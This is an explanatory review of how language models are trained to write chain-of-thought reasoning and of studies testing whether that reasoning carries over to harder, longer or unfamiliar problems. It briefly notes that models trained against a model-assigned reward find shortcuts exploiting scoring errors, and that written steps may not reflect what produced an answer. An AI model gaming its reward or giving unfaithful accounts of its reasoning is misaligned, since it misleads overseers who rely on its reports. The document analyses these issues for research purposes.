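# Relying on learned chain-of-thought reasoning for harder and unfamiliar problems

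## What is chain-of-thought reasoning, and in what ways can it be unreliable?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model (a program that continues a piece of writing) writes before its answer. Suppose a model is asked how many unbroken eggs are left in three boxes of six after two eggs break. It can answer immediately, or it can first write that three sixes make eighteen and that eighteen minus two is sixteen, and then answer sixteen. Writing out the steps works much better on harder questions in mathematics and programming, and since 2024 developers have trained models, called reasoning models, specifically to write long chains of thought before answering.

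Developers do most of this training on problems with known answers or answers a program can check. Users then give the models longer and less familiar problems, including some that nobody has solved, so it matters in practice whether the learned way of reasoning still works on them.

### How a model writes its steps

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the software adds that token to the end of the text. Then the whole computation runs again on the slightly longer text. For a question x and an output y of T tokens, the probability of the output is a product:

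p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The formula is the same for reasoning tokens and answer tokens. The answer is the last few tokens, and the reasoning steps can affect it because the model computes it from text that includes them. But the steps may have no effect, since the formula also allows a model whose answer depends only on the question.

A language model performs a fixed amount of computation in each pass through its network, however hard the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits problems of fixed depth but fails on problems where the number of steps depends on the input. Writing out the reasoning helps because the text stores partial results and each new token brings another pass. The paper cites a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer (the network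 design behind most current language models) can simulate any computation of t(n) steps if it may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n. This result shows that some setting of the network could do the computation, but not that training will find that setting.

The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google. Without changing the model itself, they put eight word problems with handwritten step-by-step solutions in front of the question, and the model continued in the same style. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, this gave the best result recorded at the time on GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems. In two control experiments, the prompts called for a row of dots in place of the steps, or for the steps after the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same as with no steps,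 so neither the extra tokens alone nor a reminder of relevant facts explains the gain. The method also required a large model. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent chains that made no sense.

### From prompting to training

Prompting draws on whatever earlier training put into the model. To get more, developers train on reasoning directly, and they have two main methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written solutions to problems that the developer has collected. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines it as adjusting the model so that each token of a solution becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Good solutions are expensive, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a Chinese developer's report on its first reasoning models, adds that human solutions often leave out the parts where the solver reflects and checks.

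Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, requires a way to check answers but no written solutions. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model generates several attempts at a question, an automatic check gives each a 1 or a 0, and an update makes the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less so. The check compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics and runs tests for code. DeepSeek's version samples sixteen attempts per question and scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are right, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. Most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from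 the starting model.

DeepSeek applied this to a model that had not been fine-tuned on solutions, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began going back over earlier steps without having been given examples of this. R1-Zero's text was hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the R1 model in more stages, including fine-tuning on readable chains. OpenAI had released o1 in 2024, and by March 2026 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called RLVR the dominant way to train reasoning models.

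The reward in this recipe depends only on the answer and the layout, so a chain with a mistake in the middle and the right answer at the end receives the same reward as a flawless one. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that the answer depends on it. The recipe also requires a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek-AI describes tasks without one as an open challenge, because when a second model assigns the reward, the model in training tends to find shortcuts that exploit errors in its scoring.

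### What counts as outside training

A model's training distribution is the range of problems in its training data and how often each kind occurs. A problem is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it falls outside that range in length, depth, form or the strategy it needs.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, put a number on the difference. They use the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of cases. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They then give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

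test error ≤ training error + 2B · TV + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss on a single problem and n is the number of training examples. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound adds no information once the distance reaches one half. The distance is 1 when every test problem is longer than any in training. The bound can therefore be informative only close to the training distribution, and performance further away has to be measured by experiment.

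In practice researchers sort the differences by kind, and four kinds will recur.

A problem can need more steps than the examples a model has seen. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving a model worked examples that joined the last letters of two-word names ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"), then testing it on names of three and four words. A longer problem doesn't always need more steps. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, point out that a long string of repeated letters may need no thought, while a short logic puzzle may need a great deal. Similarly, a model can recall 3 × 4 from memory but has to carry out a procedure for 47 × 89.

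A problem can require familiar steps in a new combination. In one example from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of matched training and test problems in mathematics, a model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, finding the roots of a polynomial. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Someone with both skills can factor each polynomial and find the common factor, x² + 1.

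A problem's wording or format can change without changing the mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested base versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model family, on the same competition questions with and without the chat version's layout. The base models had never trained on that layout, and their accuracy dropped sharply when it was used.

A problem can also require a new strategy. In another *OMEGA* pair, the training problems involve counting the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which can be done case by case. The test problem is to count the words of length n when each of three letters is available n − 1 times. The number of cases now grows with n, so it is quicker to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

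Real problems tend to involve several of these differences at once. A longer proof usually also needs a combination of steps that no shorter one needed, so a failure alone does not show which difference caused it.

### One problem, three failures

A shelf holds 7 books, and Ana adds 2 parcels with 2 books in each. How many books are on the shelf now? The parcels contain 2 × 2 = 4 books, so the shelf now holds 7 + 4 = 11. Here are three faulty runs of a model on this word problem.

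| What the model writes | Answer given | Is the answer right? | Is each step valid? | Did the steps produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parcels × 2 books = 4 books; 7 + 4 = 11 | 12 | No | Yes | Yes, with a slip in copying |
| 2 parcels + 2 books = 4 books; 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 parcels × 2 books = 4 books; 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |

Everybody measures the failure in the top row, a wrong answer. It usually comes with a wrong step, but not always. Zhao and colleagues trained small models that wrote the steps correctly and still got almost every answer wrong.

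In the middle row, the model adds the number of parcels to the number of books in each, which makes no sense but happens to give the correct answer, 4. Written reasoning is valid when its steps are correct and follow from one another, so this reasoning is invalid. Nwadike and colleagues also require the steps to agree with the final answer, so by their standard the text in the top row, taken as a whole, is invalid too. Checking the answer in the middle row will not catch the mistake, but with 3 parcels of 4 books the same method gives 7 new books instead of 12. Wei and colleagues found a similar mistake in 2 of the 50 correct answers they read.

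The failure in the bottom row is hard to detect because the text contains no errors. Suppose the model had seen this puzzle in training and recalled the 11 from memory, without using the steps. The reasoning is then valid but lacks faithfulness, because it does not reflect what produced the answer. Rereading the text won't reveal this, so one has to intervene, for instance by changing the 4 to a 6 and letting the model continue. If the steps are load-bearing, meaning that they determine the answer, the model should now give 13. If it still gives 11, the steps probably did not matter, though the model may also have noticed the planted error and corrected it. Later sections cover how often reasoning models fail in these two ways.

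People who rely on reasoning models for new problems infer, usually implicitly, that reasoning which worked on problems we could check will also work on those we cannot. This is a reasonable enough inference, and people trust accountants on much the same grounds. But it assumes that the written steps show how the model got its answers, that its method is sound, and that the method also works on the new problems. A high score on checkable problems is not direct evidence for any of these assumptions. For example, a model that adds the number of parcels to the number of books in each, when it should multiply them, gets full marks as long as every problem has two parcels of two books. The following sections examine the evidence on whether the inference holds, and under what conditions.

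### Why outsiders often cannot tell whether a problem is new

Testing the inference requires problems that are new to the model, and outsiders often can't tell which problems are new to a commercial model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the least disclosed topics. None of the thirteen adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports scores.

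Developers may know only roughly what their training data contains. DeepSeek-AI says that it did not deliberately add synthetic data when training the base model for R1, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This pattern is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

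A model that can complete a problem verbatim has almost certainly seen it before. Failing to complete it doesn't show that the problem is unfamiliar, because the model may have seen a paraphrase or thousands of similar problems. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of someone who has done three school-style word problems and may have to reason through the fourth, while someone who has done 10,000 can do the next one by habit. Similarly, a problem and its wording may both be new to a model that is already familiar with that kind of problem.

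Researchers can make sure a problem is new to a model in two ways, and each has a limitation. They can generate new problems, as Wu and colleagues did with random arithmetic expressions, but these are still examples of a very familiar kind of problem. Or they can train models from scratch on data they fully control. Zhao and colleagues did this with short strings of letters and two simple operations on them, so they could say exactly what was new and in which respect, but their models and puzzles were much simpler than the models people want to rely on and the problems they want to solve.

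## Does reasoning learned from easy examples carry over to harder problems?

Solutions to easy problems are cheaper to write and check than solutions to hard ones, so it would be convenient if a model could learn from easy problems and then solve hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. The most direct way to test for it is to train a model to imitate worked solutions to one set of problems and then give it harder ones. (Reinforcement learning is the subject of the next section.)

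The experiments seem to give conflicting results. In some, accuracy falls from 100% to zero when a problem has one step more or fewer than the training examples. In others, models solve most problems of a length not included in the training examples.

### Letter puzzles with a fully known training set

Zhao and colleagues (August 2025, revised January 2026) report the most pessimistic results, using puzzles about letter strings. The puzzles use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so AABD becomes NNOQ. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so NNOQ becomes NOQN. Each query contains a string and the operations to apply. For AABD with F1 and then F2, the model should write NNOQ, note that F2 remains, and answer NOQN.

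The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and trained only on such puzzles. When a test used the same pair of operations as training, the models got the steps and the answer right 100% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then changed the puzzles in various ways.

In the most telling test, a model practised three pairs of operations (F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1) and then had to do the fourth, F2 F2. It had practised both operations in both positions, but it got only 0.01% of the puzzles right, and those by coincidence. F1 and F2 give the same result for a few strings, such as ANAN, so a model that applies the wrong operation to them still gets the right answer. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01% and is enough to explain the score.

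The model may have failed because, in its training set, F1 came second whenever F2 came first. It could have learned to read the second operation from the query, or to always apply F1 after F2. Both rules fit the training data, and they give different answers only on F2 F2 puzzles. Another model, trained only on F1 F2, made the same kind of mistake. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. A second F1 would have led back to HUSP.

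A shortcut like this sometimes gives the right answer. Models trained on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 got 100% of the answers right but 0% of the intermediate steps. They applied the operations in the old order, which gives the same result for these two. Zhao and colleagues then added a third operation, which reverses the string. The order of reversing and shifting does affect the result, and models trained on one order got 0% of the answers right on the other.

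Some of the other zeros in the paper are less informative. Models trained only on F1 F1 scored 0% on F2 F2, but they had never seen F2 and nothing in the query explained what it does, so a person couldn't have solved those puzzles either. A test with new letters is fairer. A model that had only seen strings of the letters A to M was given NNNQ, and its first step was to apply F2, which moves a letter to the end. This doesn't require knowing anything about the letter, but the model wrote AACE instead of NNQN.

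Models also failed completely when the length of the strings changed. Those trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, leaving out a letter.

The number of steps had a similar effect. A model trained on puzzles that apply F1 twice was given AABD with a single F1, for which the correct output is NNOQ. The model wrote NOAZNNOQ and then answered AABD. The last four letters of its reasoning are the right answer, but it applied F1 again, as it had in every training example, which returned the original string. When Zhao and colleagues mixed one-step and two-step puzzles, a larger share of one-step puzzles raised one-step accuracy but lowered two-step accuracy.

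The last group of tests changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing random parts of the query. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, and insertions lowered it the most. But some of these edits also changed the puzzle itself. Deleting a letter from APPL leaves a three-letter puzzle, and deleting an operation changes the number of steps, so part of the drop is probably the length problem again. Noise in the other parts of the query, which leaves the puzzle unchanged, had less effect.

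The models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up just 0.015% of the data in a further round of fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch because it extends the training distribution slightly without closing other gaps. It also requires someone to know which combination is missing.

### Do the results apply to larger models?

These models were trained only on the puzzles, so the findings may not apply to large language models. A large language model has been trained on sums of many lengths and instructions in many forms, so it might have learned more general procedures. Zhao and colleagues concede that their puzzles lack much of the richness of natural language.

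Zhao and colleagues give two replies in the revised paper. First, model size made little difference. Larger models learned the training puzzles faster but failed in the same places. Second, they fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on puzzles with two operations. Both models had given random answers to the puzzles before this training. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which both the steps and the answer were right.

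| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of practised operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations | 0% | 0.26% |
| Two operations, 5% noise | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| Two operations, 30% noise | 1.09% | 0.22% |

These numbers show that pretraining alone does not prevent the failure. They are weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, because the fine-tuning was so narrow. It ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, and the models in the step test were fine-tuned only on two-step puzzles. That much repetition may well teach a model to write two steps regardless of the query, even if it handled varying lengths well before. The result is therefore a serious warning for anyone who fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of in-house problems, but it does not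 show how a model behaves after training on problems of many kinds and lengths.

### Real questions sorted by difficulty

When researchers test a pretrained model on real questions, they cannot control what it has already seen, but they can rank the questions by difficulty, fine-tune the model on one level and test it on another. In 2024, Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

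Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a less hopeful conclusion using a different measure of difficulty. Earlier studies had relied largely on human measures, such as the school year a question was meant for or the number of steps in its solution. Kordi and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Their test-takers were language models. They collected published results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six question sets, and fitted the simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model:

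P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units above the difficulty, the chance is about 88%, and if it is 2 units below, about 12%. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers.

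The resulting ranking is very stable. Kordi and colleagues repeated the estimate with a random quarter of the models and got almost exactly the same ranking. But the ranking has little to do with what people find difficult. One question in the hardest tenth comes from third-grade science and asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both fairly large models, got it wrong.

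Kordi and colleagues then divided each question set into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before fine-tuning. They did this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank as the gap widened. On MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring easy bins, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the range upwards. Transfer also declined from hard questions to easy ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones than it had been with no fine-tuning, so a good score on very hard problems doesn't guarantee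 a good score on easy ones. Transfer also varied between the model families. On GSM8K, the word problems from the previous section, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer across levels and the Llama models showed almost none.

Several things limit what these declines show. The bins are small, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K and about 1,200 each for MMLU-Pro, the largest set. Fine-tuning can also hurt a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, every model got worse, so they substituted correct solutions that the models had written themselves. Much of the experiment also doesn't test written reasoning. In two of the sets, the training examples shown in the paper have only an answer as the target, such as "False" or the letter B. The tests also allowed at most 256 tokens per response,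 while reasoning models often write thousands.

The conflict with Hase and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions right before training, 43% after training on easy questions and 44% after training on hard ones. Easy data is then almost as good as hard data, as Hase and colleagues found, but it also hardly helps with hard questions, as Kordi and colleagues found. Kordi and colleagues themselves point to differences in how difficulty is measured and how many levels it is divided into. Many questions that people consider hard will be easy for a model, and with only two or three levels, most of the transfer is between neighbouring levels. They add that Hase and colleagues had already noticed that the benefit may decline once the gap in difficulty is large enough.

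Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, ran a similar experiment in which the training solutions did include written steps. Their problems ask whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, and a random guess is right one time in three. They measure difficulty from the structure of the problem:

complexity = √(Σ wₒ · nₒ + γ · h)

Here nₒ is the number of times a logical operator such as "not", "or" or "every" occurs, wₒ is that operator's weight, h is the number of inference steps and γ is the weight of each step. They split the problems into easy, medium and hard, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one level at a time.

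Overall accuracy barely depended on the difficulty of the training problems. It was 61.3% after training on easy problems only, 58.8% after medium, 61.9% after hard and 60.6% after a mixture. With 1,500 test problems, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the ranking means little. But training on hard problems improved accuracy on hard problems and substantially reduced it on the rest, while training on easy or medium problems did not improve accuracy on hard ones and sometimes reduced it. This agrees with Kordi and colleagues' findings on transfer from easy to hard and from hard to easy, with a different task and measure of difficulty.

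Varied training data helped only if the easy problems stayed in. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on easy, then medium, then hard problems, its accuracy dropped to 56.6%, slightly below the 57.7% it scored before any fine-tuning, apparently because it had forgotten the earlier material. When they kept the easier problems in the mix as they added harder ones, accuracy rose to 65.0%, though this version also had an extra stage of training that combined ordinary language with formal logic. It still solved only 46.8% of the most complex problems, up from 39.4%.

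### Evidence that written steps help

Unlike these experiments, *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on steps with training on answers alone and found a very large difference.

One of their tasks is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers, which is the longest rising series that can be left by deleting numbers from the list. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, the length of series such as 3, 4, 5. A simple procedure goes through the list and records, for each number, the length of the longest rising series that ends there, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. It also keeps track of the largest length so far. Wang and colleagues trained one small model on lists and answers, and another on lists with all these intermediate values written out. On a complexity measure based on length, the training lists were at levels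 4 and 16, and the test lists were at level 10.

A second task is to count the ways of reaching the end of a row in steps of one, two or three squares when some squares are forbidden. The training rows had lengths 20 and 40, and the test rows had length 30. The third task, which had two versions, is to work out linear equations from examples and then use them. This task used a fine-tuned version of an existing model, Phi-3.5-mini, and the test had different numbers of variables and equations than in training.

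| Task | Answers only, familiar problems | Answers only, new problems | Full steps, familiar problems | Full steps, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Counting paths | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Equations, version 1 | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Equations, version 2 | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |

If anything, the comparison on the first two tasks understates the benefit of steps, because the models that wrote steps also had to get the intermediate values right. More data did not close the gap. After 10 million examples, models trained on answers alone were almost perfect on familiar problems but got only about 30% of the new ones right.

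The steps had to be fairly complete, however. When Wang and colleagues randomly removed steps from the training solutions, models that saw only 30% or 50% of the steps did worse on new problems than models that saw all of them. Repeating relevant information just before the step that uses it also helped. On the second version of the equations task, models trained with these reminders got 95.2% of the new problems right, compared with 55.8% for models trained without them.

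*Learning Minimal Contexts* (2026) proposes an explanation for such results. A model may need only a few of the preceding tokens to predict the next one correctly. In column addition, for example, the next digit depends on two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. If the model learns to find those few tokens and ignore the rest, it can solve a longer sum by repeating the same step more times. The paper tests this on small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, with test problems entirely outside the training distribution. Training on written steps led the models to rely on a small and stable set of relevant tokens, and they generalised well. Keeping the input layout consistent helped further, while worked examples in the prompt were unnecessary.

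These results bear directly on the claim by Zhao and colleagues that reasoning works only as far as the test problems resemble the training problems. By their measure, the total variation distance from the previous section, lists at a level of complexity that never occurs in training are at the maximum distance of 1, whether or not the solutions include steps. Yet one kind of training gave 14% on such lists and the other gave 75%, so the distance between whole problems and the training data cannot be what decides the outcome. It seems to matter more whether the individual steps are familiar and whether the model has learned to choose the next step from the right information.

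### Why the results differ

The results of the two sets of small-model experiments can both be right, because different rules fit their training data. In the step experiments on the letter puzzles, the models that failed completely had seen only one number of steps. Such data doesn't show that the number of steps should depend on the query, so a rule like "always write two steps" fits it. A model trained on both short and long lists cannot use such a rule and has to learn when to stop. Zhao and colleagues' own results give some support to this explanation. When they packed the training text in a way that exposed models to a range of lengths, performance on new string lengths improved.

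The new lists and rows in the experiments by Wang and colleagues were also between the training examples in size. A model that has practised on rows of 20 and 40 squares has already handled every position in a row of 30. Accuracy still fell by around 20 percentage points, even though this is easier than going from short rows to longer ones, which is what "harder" usually means. Going beyond the longest training example is especially difficult, for reasons covered later under the theory of length generalisation.

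The choice of baseline also affects how favorable the conclusions sound. Wang and colleagues compare training on steps with training on answers, and find that training on steps works much better. Zhao and colleagues compare performance on new puzzles with a perfect score on old ones, and count an output as correct only if every letter is right. By that standard, a score of 75% would also count as a clear drop.

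Finally, real questions can be hard for reasons other than the number of steps. A longer list of numbers requires repeating the same procedure more times, but a question in the hardest bin of Kordi and colleagues may depend on a fact that most models don't know, or on wording that misleads them. Practice on easier questions teaches neither the missing fact nor how to recognize the misleading wording. Their method cannot distinguish these causes of difficulty because it uses only the record of which models answered correctly.

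The hopeful results offer limited reassurance because they come from synthetic tasks, where a known procedure supplies complete and uniform steps for every training example. Anyone with such a procedure could run it on the hard problem and would not need a language model. Most problems that people want a reasoning model to solve have no such procedure, and the available solutions skip steps, as DeepSeek-AI observed of human ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic tasks and that measuring how fine-grained the steps are in ordinary written reasoning is still an open problem. On current evidence, imitation carries over best when a harder problem consists of familiar steps and the training examples varied enough to rule out shortcuts. Someone with a new problem can often judge, at least roughly, whether its steps are familiar, but usually cannot see the training data to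 check whether the examples varied enough.

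## Does reinforcement learning make reasoning carry over further?

Imitation training needs written solutions, and a model trained on a narrow set of them often learns a rule that fails on harder problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a way to check answers, so a model can practise on problems without written solutions and find its own way to solve them. Reasoning learned this way often carries over better to somewhat harder problems of a familiar kind. The evidence on new combinations of skills is mixed, and RLVR has so far barely improved results on problems that need a new strategy.

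### How an update changes the model

As the first section described, RLVR weights each attempt at a problem by how its reward compares with the rest of its group. If a share p of the attempts is correct, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives these weights:

correct attempt: +√((1 − p) / p)

wrong attempt: −√(p / (1 − p))

The rarer outcome always gets the weight that is larger in magnitude. If only one of sixteen attempts is correct, it gets a weight of +3.9 and each wrong attempt gets −0.26. If fifteen are correct, each gets +0.26 and the single failure gets −3.9.

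The training software then adjusts the probability of each token according to its attempt's weight. It usually limits how far one update can go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a common version, which maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

A is the attempt's weight, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Since every token in an attempt has the same weight, a wrong step in a correct attempt also becomes more probable. A later section covers how this affects the written reasoning.

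On hard problems, all sixteen attempts often fail, in which case every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt fails all sixteen only 3% of the time, but this rises to 72% with a 2% chance and 98% with a 0.1% chance. Direct practice on a problem can therefore only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. Practice on easier problems can still help if it raises the chance of success on a hard problem enough for the model to start producing correct attempts.

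### Problems on which every attempt fails

In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by rewriting hard problems in easier formats. They had Qwen3 4B, a small open model, attempt thousands of difficult mathematics problems 64 times each, and kept the 8,922 it never solved. Many of these were flawed, for example because they referred to a missing figure, so the researchers used only the 958 for which GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, usually reached the recorded answer.

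One problem asks for the largest number of cells in a 9 × 9 board that one can cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. The answer is 21. The easiest version offers four options (18, 21, 24 and 15), the next offers ten, the third shows part of the answer, such as "2_", and the last is the original question. The model always has to write out the number, and a problem moves to the next format once at least half the model's attempts are correct.

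With four options, the untrained model got 33.8% of the problems right, against 25% for random guessing. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about two thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which the training also rewarded. This is a good reason to move to formats where guesses are less likely to be right.

After training, Qwen solved 10.1% of the original hard problems and Llama 3.2 3B solved 8.6%, both up from zero. Some of this gain may come from remembering answers, because Chen and colleagues describe only their other five tests as held out. Average accuracy on those five tests rose by about 4 points for each model, which is better evidence that the reasoning carried over.

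Ordinary RLVR on the same hard problems left Llama at zero but raised Qwen to 6.4%, though it should have taught neither model anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that rare successes may explain Qwen's gain, or the odd tendency of Qwen models to improve even when rewards carry little information. The first explanation is quite plausible, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail 64 times in a row about half the time. However, Qwen's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 46.9% to 31.9%.

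### Harder problems, new combinations and new strategies

*OMEGA*, the set of matched mathematics problems from the first section, separately tests three ways a problem can go beyond training. Sun and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,000 training problems at a time.

The exploratory test measures whether a model can apply a method it has practised to larger problems. For instance, a model practises counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then has to do the same for a twelve-sided polygon. Sun and colleagues trained on the two lowest levels of difficulty and tested on higher ones. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 on harder problems.

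The gains also disappeared as the problems got harder. When the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, training on difficulty levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4.

The compositional test requires two skills that the model has practised only separately. Practice usually improved the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points, but accuracy on the combined problems hardly changed. Accuracy did not improve on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, the example in the first section. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a related one.

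The transformative test looks like the training problems but defeats the practised method. Suppose a model has learned to solve equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0 by listing the possible rational roots and trying each. The test then asks it to solve

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

This equation has no rational roots, so the list is useless. But substituting x = t − 2/t cancels the middle terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, and both give the same real root, x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4 ≈ 0.196.

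Reinforcement learning rarely helped with problems that needed a new approach, and accuracy often stayed at 0%. Accuracy on one group of these problems rose 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on the simplest ones. On problems about the rank of a matrix, the model's accuracy rose 56 points on the familiar kind but fell from 70% to about 40% on those that needed a new approach. Rewarding a method that works in training apparently made the model less likely to try other methods.

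*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applied the same three tests to programming and got a different result for combinations. A model practised writing simulations with one feature at a time, such as rotating boxes or moving boxes. It then wrote fully correct programs for 60–70% of the problems that combined two features, up from almost none. The paper's explanation is that a model can simply put two pieces of simulation code into one program, whereas *OMEGA*'s combinations require new reasoning steps. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues had deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. The success rate on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution stayed near zero in programming too.

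### The same procedure in words, graphs and code

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) kept the underlying problem the same and varied only its presentation. Their main task is to find the shortest time a job can take when some steps can run in parallel. Mowing a lawn, for example, requires getting the mower out (5 minutes), checking the fuel (5) and the parts (15), starting the mower (5) and mowing (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the job takes 85 minutes.

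The problems come in three versions, all solved by the same procedure. One describes the job in words. Another lists the steps as a graph, with each step's duration and the steps that follow it. The third gives a Python function that computes the longest path through such a graph, and the solver has to find its output.

Models trained on one version improved a great deal on that version but little or not at all on the others, and some got worse on them. This was true for RLVR and three kinds of supervised fine-tuning, and for models from three families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Given a problem in words, a model trained only on graphs added up all the durations, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn.

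Transfer from easy to hard problems worked much better. Lin and colleagues trained models only on small problems, with at most 14 steps and links in total, and tested them on larger ones in the same version. Every method helped except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, and RLVR helped the most. Models therefore had more trouble with a change in presentation than with larger problems, although a person would probably have more trouble with the larger problems.

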